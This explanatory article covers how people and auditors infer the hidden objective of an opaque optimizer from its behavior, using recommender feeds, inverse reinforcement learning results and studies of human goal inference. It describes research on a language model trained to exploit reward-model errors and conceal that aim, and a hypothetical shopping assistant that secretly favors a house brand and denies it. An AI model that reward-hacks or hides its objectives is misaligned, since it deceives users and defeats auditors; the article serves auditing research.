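# How people infer the hidden objective of an opaque optimizer from its behavior

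## What an observer is trying to recover

An optimizer is a system that selects its outputs because they score highly on some measure. A route planner that returns the fastest route is an optimizer, and so is a social media feed that prioritizes posts its user will probably react to. A playlist shuffler isn't one, even if the listener enjoys the result, because it picks songs at random. Many optimizers people use every day are opaque, meaning the user sees the feed, the search results or the chatbot's answer, but never the measure used to select them.

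An observer infers the objective of an opaque optimizer by working back from its outputs to whatever its choices consistently promote. People do this casually when they complain that an app only cares about keeping them scrolling, and professional auditors do it with tools and budgets. Both usually have a stated objective to compare against, since the operator, or the chatbot itself, describes what the system is for. The worry is that the system optimizes for something else and nobody notices.

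### How a feed comes about

The optimizer that most people know best is probably the recommender system, software that predicts how a user will respond to many items and ranks them by a score built from those predictions. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes three steps. A deliberately overbroad search that takes little compute gathers every candidate that might be relevant, a ranking step scores each one, and a re-ranking step adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep it varied. The social network X (2026) says in the documentation for its published code that its "For You" feed draws candidates from two main pools: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from everywhere else that resemble what the user has engaged with before.

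A model then estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on. *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls this reasoning actuarial because the estimate depends largely on how similar users treated similar posts, much as an insurer prices one driver's policy using other drivers' accidents.

Finally the system combines the estimates into one number and sorts by it:

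score(item) = w₁ · P(action₁) + w₂ · P(action₂) + … + wₖ · P(actionₖ)

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight, which can be negative for actions such as blocking. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that the formula in leaked TikTok documents has nearly the same form, with terms for likes, comments and plays plus one for expected playing time. Employees typically choose the weights by hand, based on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests (which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product).

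A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a feed has three candidate posts for one user and counts only likes and replies. The probabilities are invented. The first pair of weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, comes from X's code, as reported in August in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). The second pair weights likes and replies equally.

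| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 0.5 and 5 | Score with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| A guide to bicycle repair | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| A quarrel about a politician | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

X's weights put the quarrel first and the photo last, while equal weights reverse the order, even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. But an observer can't recover the exact reply weight from this order alone. With the like weight at 0.5, any reply weight above 2.5 puts the three posts in the same order as a reply weight of 5. The next section discusses such limits on inference.

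Negative weights complicate the inference further. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's code releases by an X user called Mick, puts the weight on tapping "not interested" at −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 by December. At the August value, a 1% predicted chance of that tap would take 0.43 off the quarrel's score and drop it to the bottom, even if the user had never tapped the button.

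It is tempting to read a table of weights as a table of what the company cares about, and this is a mistake. After X's August release a claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains why this is wrong: the weights multiply predicted probabilities and not counts of past actions, and rare actions need large weights to register at all. Milli and colleagues arrive at a related point from theory. In their model, before content producers start gaming the system, the best weight for the user on each behavior is proportional to

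(how well the behavior tracks what the user values) ÷ (the variance of the system's predictions of it)

A designer who cares only about users might still give a very informative behavior a modest weight because the system predicts it badly.

The sum doesn't fully determine the feed either. JOPR reports that on X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of theirs, and ad placement can reorder what remains. An observer who sees only the finished feed sees the combined effect of the sum and these adjustments.

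### Five things called "the objective"

Suppose an online shop puts an AI assistant on its site. The company's purpose is to make money over many years, which includes not annoying its customers. The assistant uses a product search that ranks results with a formula weighing predicted clicks and purchases. The language model that writes the answers was trained on a score that predicted how much human raters would like each answer. Before launch, staff added an instruction, hidden from customers, to favor the house brand. The model may also have acquired a goal during training that nobody wrote down, such as sounding certain, because raters happened to prefer confident answers.

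A customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a kettle, and it very confidently recommends the shop's own, rather expensive one. Any of the five could have contributed to that recommendation. If the customer concludes that the assistant is pushing the house brand, they are right about the deployment instruction but wrong about the training signal, which had nothing to do with brands. Whether their answer counts as correct depends on which of the five the examiner is asking about. Experiments with feeds usually check people's answers against the ranking formula, whereas an audit of a language model may check them against the goal the model learned, so a success rate from one doesn't apply to the other.

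A ranking formula most often differs from the company's purpose because it relies on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what someone wants. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a thumbs-up. Milli and colleagues recount that internal evidence later tied the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Although the formula had no term for misinformation, it gave weight to a reaction that misinformation attracted.

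Something similar seems to happen on X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who completed a survey of their personal values. The researchers compared each user's "Following" feed, which shows accounts the user chose, with the algorithmic "For You" feed, and found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with the user's values. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the ranking formula counts replies. A user who decides that the feed is designed to make them angry is therefore describing an effect that the study supports, but is wrong about the formula, because anger is not one of the actions X says it predicts.

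Users' behavior is ambiguous in the same way. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers screened out people who didn't have it. A feed that follows what these people do will depart from what they say they want, and a stated objective like "showing you what interests you" could refer to either.

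The learned goal is the hardest of the five to pin down, because no file contains it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines objectives by behavior. A language model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not encounter in training. The objective is hidden if the model also generally does not disclose it when asked. The definition allows a model to have several objectives, even conflicting ones. It does not require that the model represent the objective internally, or that the objective match the one its developers trained for.

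The clause about new settings matters most. Marks and colleagues set out to train a model whose objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. They fed it invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. After the training, the model also exploited the other five more often than before, which would be unexpected if it had learned only 47 separate habits. That is decent evidence of an objective, and an observer who watched the model only on the 47 familiar errors would have missed it.

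A feed can't answer questions, so whether its objective is hidden depends on whether the operator discloses it. X's ranking weights are public, so they are not hidden in this sense, although presumably few users have looked them up. The shop's instruction to favor the house brand becomes a hidden objective if the assistant consistently follows it but denies the preference when a customer asks.

### Detecting, identifying and predicting

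People tend to use "figuring out" a system to mean three different things. Detection is noticing that the system optimizes for something other than its stated objective. Identification is correctly naming what it promotes. Prediction is forecasting its next choices.

The kettle customer might detect a hidden objective without identifying it. They notice that the recommendations lean toward expensive products and attribute this to sales commission, when the actual cause is the house-brand instruction. They might also predict the assistant's answers without identifying its objective. If they have noticed that it always names the most expensive kettle, they will predict correctly as long as that kettle is the house brand, but will be wrong once a sale makes another kettle the most expensive.

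People can predict an algorithm's behavior without knowing how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) compare this to using a refrigerator's controls without understanding thermodynamics. Their other example is a large language model that sorts posts into political and non-political. Most people could guess its labels quite well because they would sort the posts the same way themselves. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that spotting an AI's errors and predicting its behavior are distinct tasks, so being good at one doesn't show that someone is good at the other.

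The reverse failure, identifying the objective without being able to predict behavior, is easy to produce on X. Anyone can learn from the published code that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but they still can't tell which post will come next, because the probabilities of replies and likes come from a trained model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* pointed out that the company's release lacked information about the training data and the final model, and the trained model that X added in May 2026 is a miniature. A person can also identify the objective without inferring anything from behavior. Someone who has read in the news that feeds maximize engagement can give the right answer about a feed they have never looked at.

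If a study of detection tests people only on assistants rigged with a hidden objective, someone who believes that every assistant has a secret agenda will get a perfect score. The study therefore also needs to include honest assistants and count false alarms, meaning reports of a hidden objective where there is none. People have detected something only if they raise the alarm more often for the rigged assistants than for the honest ones.

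Even then, the share of accusations that are correct depends partly on how common hidden objectives are. If 50 of 1,000 assistants have one, an observer who flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will make 40 correct accusations and 190 false ones. A regulator acting on these accusations would be wrong about five times out of six.

Many effects of ordinary engineering can be mistaken for signs of a hidden objective. A user of X who refreshes the feed and gets almost the same posts again might think someone is determined to make them look at those posts. JOPR traces the repetition to a cache that lets the system reuse its pool of already scored posts for three minutes after building a feed.

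### What the user sees and what an overseer sees

An ordinary user sees only the items the system shows them, not the ones it rejected. On X, according to JOPR, the system gathers a few thousand candidates and shows 35. The rejected items reveal as much about the objective as the chosen ones. A feed full of quarrels is evidence that the system favors quarrels if the candidates included hundreds of holiday photos, but not if the user's friends post only quarrels.

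The user also has no comparison group. The score multiplies a weight by a prediction about that user, and the feed shows neither. Someone may see a lot of quarrels because replies carry a high weight or because they have often replied to quarrels before. Other people's feeds would help to separate the two explanations, particularly if those people had different habits, but a user rarely sees those feeds and never sees the feed they would have had under other weights. The weights also change. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed after an earlier code release that platforms adjust their ranking formulas frequently, so a conclusion that was right in August may be wrong by December.

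Operators sometimes let observers see a little more. Social Media Today reported that in August 2026 X began testing a tool that lets some randomly chosen established accounts download any labels the company had attached to their posts over the past month. The labels could show whether X has marked a given post for restriction, which users had often suspected but couldn't check. They don't show a reader why one post outranked another.

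An overseer may be a company's own safety staff, a regulator or an outside auditor, and how much more they can see than a user varies widely. People inside the company can read the formula and the deployment instructions, look up rejected candidates if the system logs them, and run A/B tests, which supply the comparison group that users lack. They still have to study the system's effects. Facebook's staff knew the weight on the angry reaction because Facebook had set it, but they needed internal research to learn what effect it had.

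Outsiders may have only black-box access, which means they can give the system inputs and see its outputs but can't inspect its internals or training data. A chatbot customer has similar access, but an auditor has more time and can ask the same question in many ways. When Marks and colleagues had four teams audit their reward-pleasing model, they gave three teams the model and its training data. They gave the fourth only black-box access, to check that the objective was hidden well enough to make the exercise challenging.

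## Why different objectives can produce the same behavior

Suppose a feed has three posts for a user. Post A has 900 likes and the system predicts the user will view it for 6 minutes. Post B has 400 likes and 4 predicted minutes, and post C has 100 likes and 2 predicted minutes. The feed shows them in the order A, B, C. Ranking by likes and ranking by predicted minutes would both produce this order, so the user can't tell from these posts which one the feed uses.

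Then post D turns up, with only 50 likes but 9 predicted minutes.

| Post | Likes | Predicted minutes | Place by likes | Place by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 400 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 50 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

An objective is identifiable if a perfect reasoner could single it out from the available observations. Posts A, B and C aren't enough to do this. Adding D makes the objective identifiable if likes and minutes are the only candidates and the user knows the predicted minutes, which real feeds don't show.

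Real feeds usually mix several quantities. If the score is likes plus k times minutes, D comes last when k is below about 7, third when k is between 7 and 70, second when it is between 70 and about 283, and first above that. A user who sees D at the top has learned that a minute counts for more than about 283 likes, but can't tell whether likes count at all. More posts would narrow the range of possible values for k. But no post can distinguish a feed that ranks by likes from one that ranks by the square root of likes, because the two always produce the same order. How often real ranking rules agree is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

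### Rewards that leave behavior unchanged

A shopping assistant's objective is harder to infer than that of a feed of four posts, because each of the assistant's choices affects what happens next. Researchers usually model such a system as an agent in a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function that gives a number to each state or action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer the reward function from the policy.

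Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions under which a given policy is the best one, and found that there is typically a large set of them. They called this degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

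(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a gives them for action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onward. The inequality requires that the agent never gain by switching to a for one step. Each requirement rules out some reward functions, but a whole region of them remains. That region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same total.

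Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that fit the observed policy by picking the one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The result depends partly on this selection rule, and a different rule could pick a different reward function.

Some of these alternative reward functions look like quite different motives. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the researchers show that a designer can add a certain kind of bonus to any reward function without changing the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write this "potential shaping" as

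R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent moves from state s to state s′ by action a, and Φ is any function that gives a number to each state, with zero for states that end the process.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 10 points when a customer buys a kettle and nothing otherwise, with γ at 0.9. Let Φ be 4 while the kettle is in the customer's basket and 0 otherwise. The reshaped reward gives 3.6 points when the customer puts the kettle in the basket, takes away 4 if they remove it, and gives 6 for the purchase. The totals are the same as under the original reward, although a reader might conclude from this list that the assistant cares about baskets. A customer who adds the kettle and then buys it brings in 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 points, and one who adds it and then removes it brings in 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0. Along any path, the Φ terms cancel except the starting state's, which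 no policy can change.

Without the deduction for removing the kettle, an assistant that could talk a customer into adding and removing the kettle forever would collect about 19 points, compared with 9 for a prompt sale. Ng, Harada and Russell trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that lack this kind of canceling deduction. They also prove that shaping and multiplying by a positive number are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

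### How much the data leave open

Skalse and colleagues ask how much ambiguity remains when an observer has unlimited data of a given kind. They find that an observer can learn less from a perfect agent than from a slightly erratic one. If an agent makes serious mistakes rarely and minor ones often, the observer can infer how much the agent loses by each mistake from its frequency, whereas a flawless agent's behavior only shows which action is best. The same would hold for a feed that occasionally swaps two posts, and does so more often when their scores are close. Over many refreshes, an observer could estimate the gap between the scores from the frequency of swaps, but if the feed always sorted perfectly, the observer could learn only which post scores higher.

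Whether leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Any reward function that fits an agent's observed behavior is enough to predict the agent in the same setting, but reward functions that fit equally well can lead to different behavior in a new one. Suppose that when a shopping assistant recommends a kettle, half of customers buy it and half leave the site. An assistant that gets 10 points for a sale and one that gets 10 points for driving the customer away both expect 5 points from recommending. If staying silent is worth 4 points, both recommend. In a shop where 90% of customers buy after a recommendation and the rest leave, the first assistant expects 9 points and still recommends, while the second expects 1 and stays silent.

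Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward can depend on what follows an action, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another with different transition probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, start from the same difficulty and conclude that carrying an agent's behavior over to a new setting requires an extra criterion for choosing among the candidate reward functions. This is a problem for observers worried about hidden objectives, because the new setting is usually the one they care about.

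### Goal or competence?

The results so far assume that the observer knows how good the agent is at achieving its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output that policy regardless.

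Their argument uses three explanations of the same policy. Here they are for the shop's assistant, where R gives 1 point to each recommendation the assistant actually makes and 0 to every other.

| Reward function | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R | Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | The observed recommendations |
| −R | Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | The observed recommendations |
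| Zero for everything | Indifferent: follows a fixed habit whatever the reward | The observed recommendations |

R is a rather empty motive, because Armstrong and Mindermann build it from the behavior itself. But flipping both signs also works on sensible explanations. If "it wants to sell the house brand and is good at it" fits the data, so does "it wants to avoid selling the house brand and gets every decision backward".

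Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the backward one, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of the policy. Each of the three explanations in the table adds only a few lines to that description, so all three are close to the minimum length. Flipping two signs also adds very little. A realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each of their biases is and when it operates, so it is probably longer. This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the right explanation is short.

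Watching the agent in more environments may not help, because an anti-rational agent with reversed goals acts just like a rational agent with the original goals in every environment.

A milder version of the problem is common, even though nobody seriously suspects a shopping assistant of being anti-rational. When an assistant recommends an overpriced kettle, it may be bad at serving the customer or good at serving the shop, and people can't tell which from the recommendation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people nevertheless judge each other's motives constantly, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation.

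### What modest assumptions restore

The impossibility result applies only if the observer knows nothing about the optimizer's competence, and an observer of a commercial product usually knows something. A company that runs A/B tests would presumably notice if its ranking system put the lowest-scoring items on top. The remaining question is how much an observer must assume about competence to infer the objective.

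In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two assumptions, each added to the assumption that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. One was that the agent is close to optimal, which excludes the anti-rational explanation. The other was that the observer already knows the agent's reward on some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how it plans. The results on simulated agents were mixed. Learning the planner could beat relying on a wrong assumption about it, but the neural network they used to represent the planner introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

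An auditor can make use of tasks on which the optimizer's goal is known. For example, the auditor can ask a shop's assistant to find the cheapest kettle in a catalog that contains no house-brand products. If the assistant succeeds every time, but misses the cheapest kettle whenever the house brand is present, incompetence is a poor explanation for the failures.

An observer's assumptions about competence will still be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods treat people as noisily optimal, although people discount the future inconsistently and often dislike risk. They add that no realistic model of human behavior will be free of such errors. If tiny errors could ruin the inference, it would be unusable in practice.

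Different objectives can produce the same behavior, as *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, there is a true policy extremely close to the one the observer assumes, under which the observer's estimate of the reward is badly wrong. In the paper's example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer tries to infer whether its reward function favors numbers near 0 or near 1. The agent favors low numbers, but a bias makes it greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. It therefore picks 1, and the observer infers that it favors high numbers. Because the interval is so small, the agent's policy as a whole barely differs from the assumed one.

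The bias has to sit exactly where the observer happens to look, which is quite a coincidence. Hong and colleagues therefore look for a condition that excludes it, and derive the bound

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters, where θ̃ is the estimate and θ* is the true value. On the right side, the KL divergence measures how far the agent's true policy π* is from the assumed policy π̃, averaged over the states the agent visits. If the observer halves the divergence, the largest possible error also halves.

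The constant c comes from the strong log-concavity condition. Roughly, this requires that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found that this plausible condition fails in a simple case, a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

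Their experiments were more encouraging, because the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed policy got closer to the real one. This held for simulated agents that misjudged the physics, were short-sighted or were still learning, in small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. It also held for landings by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

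This answers the worry about small mistakes in judging competence, but not all of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct reward is identifiable. Their bound also doesn't cover the behavior that results from the inferred reward, and they acknowledge that in some environments a small error in the reward leads to a large difference in behavior.

### Goals that come apart after training

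Developers face the same ambiguity when they train an agent. The reward constrains the agent's behavior during training, but several goals may fit that behavior equally well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent has learned an unintended goal and pursues it competently in situations where it leads to different behavior than the intended goal would.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent to navigate small mazes and reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. In a maze where the red cross is the only object, an agent that seeks red things does just as well as one that seeks crosses. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects, many of which the agents had never seen, and recorded which object they reached first. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects,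 with 100 runs for each pair.

The agents' preferences between the objects in these pairs were fairly consistent, even though nothing in the training determined what they should do. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score per object using three quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, so an agent trained on red crosses was more likely to have learned to seek crosses than red objects, although its performance in training would have looked the same either way.

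This kind of consistency makes the problem harder to spot, because an agent that heads straight for the wrong object in a new maze looks more competent than one that stumbles around.

Some agents were trained a second time with a different goal object. They continued to value features of the first object even when the second shared none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and were slower to value new features, so reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. An observer who knew only the latest training objective would therefore have missed part of what these agents pursued. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. The mazes are deliberately simple, and it is unclear how well the method would work for a large language model. The method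 also needs the training history, which neither a user nor an auditor with black-box access has.

### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about which goal an agent has. In their view, a measurement of an agent's goals shows only how well some formal model fits the agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts behavior as directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming the agent is optimizing for that goal predicts the behavior well. Their first objection starts from the usual example of a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. If the cheese is removed, every route is equally good, so aimless wandering is indistinguishable from an optimal search. This objection is fairly weak, because MacDermott and colleagues prove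 that, on their measure, an agent can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect. A maze without cheese is uninformative for the same reason that posts A, B and C were.

A better objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may also want the cheese only if it can eat it today, or still come if it had to wait until tomorrow. These are different goals, and all of them fit the same run. But an experimenter can swap the cheese for a different one, or feed the mouse beforehand. A test can decide between two descriptions if they predict different behavior in some situation the experimenter can create. If they never predict different behavior, an observer who cares about what the mouse will do loses nothing by treating them as one goal. Any description of a goal is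 provisional because nobody can run every test, but the same is true of the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure.

Behavior is even harder to interpret when other agents are present, because an agent may be acting to influence them. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing a rival. An assistant that recommends a competitor's cheap kettle may be honest, or it may be building trust for a more expensive sale next month. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations become intractable once each agent has to model what the others are thinking. They are probably right about the formal measures, and an auditor should be wary of drawing conclusions from one good recommendation.

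Rajcic and Søgaard also question whether looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and checked whether a classifier could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, since the tasks only required separating two groups of artificial data points, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the result may be due to the classifiers themselves.

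Brown and Young's results are evidence against the strongest reading of the claim. One score per object was enough to predict most of their agents' choices between new pairs. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that this shows only that a model fits a system, as they said of such measurements. But Marks and colleagues define a language model's objective as consistent behavior across many settings, which requires no more than such a fit. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to treating goals as useful heuristics. An observer can describe the assistant as "promoting the house brand" or "promoting whatever the shop makes", but the choice of description doesn't affect what the assistant will recommend when the catalog changes.

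### Which observations separate objectives

Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that a better experiment can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can. The permanent kind includes the choice of units, since an agent behaves the same whether its reward is in dollars or cents. The removable kind arises when the agent has been observed only in environments where different objectives lead to the same behavior.

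In one maze, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y along the way. Moving the walls shows that it values y too. Another arrangement shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives an idea of how much it values each.

An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs surprisingly few experiments to work out how much an agent values each state. Amin and Singh's procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of states until the best and worst are known. It then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because one experiment can test many states at once, valuing 1,000 states to within 1% of the range between worst and best would take roughly 27 experiments. This figure is best read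 as a lower limit, because it assumes that the agent is optimal and that the experimenter sees what it would do in every state. Estimates from a single environment are much less accurate. In Amin and Singh's simulations on a grid of 100 squares, with rewards between 0 and 10, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points even with the best single-environment method.

Changing how much the agent values the future also helps distinguish between objectives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* why observing a noisily optimal agent in one environment isn't enough to identify its reward. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values the agent places on its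 future from each state. Observing agents with the same reward under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. For the assistant that may be recommending cheap kettles to win trust, the equivalent test is to see what it recommends to a customer who will clearly never come back.

Predicting what an agent will do elsewhere can require less than identifying its reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a weaker condition under which observations of several agents with the same reward are enough to find the best policy in a new environment, even if they don't determine the reward.

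All of these methods rely on situations in which the candidate objectives would lead to different recommendations. Suppose the assistant might be promoting the house brand, the highest price or the best reviews. If the house-brand kettle is normally both the most expensive and the best reviewed, all three objectives would normally lead the assistant to recommend it.

| Situation | If it promotes the house brand | If it promotes the highest price | If it promotes the best reviews |
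|---|---|---|---|
| Normal catalog | House kettle | House kettle | House kettle |
| House kettle is on sale, now cheaper than a rival | House kettle | Rival kettle | House kettle |
| House kettle gets bad reviews after a faulty batch | House kettle | House kettle | Rival kettle |

One conversation about the catalog during a sale and one about the catalog with a faulty batch reveal more about the assistant's objective than a thousand about the normal catalog. A customer has to wait for both events and remember what the assistant recommended before, but an auditor who can edit a copy of the catalog can simulate both in an afternoon.

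## How people reason from behavior to a goal

People infer goals from a handful of actions, usually without noticing it. Someone who sees a man walk to his car, pat his pockets and hurry back indoors concludes that he forgot his keys. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, he could also be trying to avoid his keys and choosing the wrong action at every step, but nobody considers this. Psychologists have tried to state the assumptions behind such conclusions and to test whether people reason from them.

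### Inverse planning

The best-known account is inverse planning, in which the observer asks which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the goal was before the agent acted. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

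The likelihood comes from assuming that the agent acts roughly rationally. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, the agent loses 1 point for each step (√2 for a diagonal step) until it reaches its goal, so the best route is the shortest. The modeled agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the points it expects to lose from there on. With β at 2, the agent is about seven times less likely to make a move that makes its route one step longer than to make the best move. With β at 0.5, it is only 1.6 times less likely. Because β is positive, the model excludes the backward agent.

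In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They were asked to imagine that the dot was an intelligent alien, filmed by scientists as it headed for one of the goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. A was in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, and a wall rose from the bottom edge between them and the start. When the wall was solid, people who saw the alien go over the top rated A and B about equally likely, because it could have been heading for either. When the wall had a gap, the same path led people to rate A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. People were using the route the alien didn't take as evidence of its goal. A user of a feed can't do this, because the feed doesn't show the items it rejected.

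The best-fitting version of the model lets the alien occasionally change its goal. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings over 99 clips, but a crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved toward, reached 0.96. The two differed mainly in clips where the latest moves were ambiguous but the whole path was not. In those clips, people used the whole path, as the model does. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the crude rule. So people can combine evidence over time, although in many situations they would reach the same answer from the latest moves alone.

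These correlations measure how well the model describes people's inferences, not how often those inferences are right. If the model and the observers share a wrong assumption about the agent, their inferences will match and both be wrong.

### Three sponsored items in a row

The same arithmetic works for a feed. Suppose a user considers three possible objectives, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1: the feed serves their taste, it maximizes the time they spend, or it promotes sponsors. They think a sponsored item would appear on top with probability 0.2 under each of the first two objectives and 0.6 under the third. Then they open the app three times and find a sponsored item on top each time.

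| Sponsored items so far | Serves my taste | Maximizes my time | Promotes sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

After the third sponsored item, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.0048 for "serves my taste", 0.3 × 0.2³ = 0.0024 for "maximizes my time" and 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.0216 for the sponsor hypothesis. The user's probability for the sponsor hypothesis has risen from 10% to 75%, making it three times as likely as the other two together. But "serves my taste" is still twice as likely as "maximizes my time", and more sponsored items wouldn't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally often.

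The conclusion also depends on how often the user expects a sponsor-driven feed to put a sponsored item on top. If they expect this with probability 0.27 instead of 0.6, seeing three sponsored items on top in a row raises the probability of the sponsor hypothesis only to about 0.21. They would need to see eleven in a row for it to reach 0.75.

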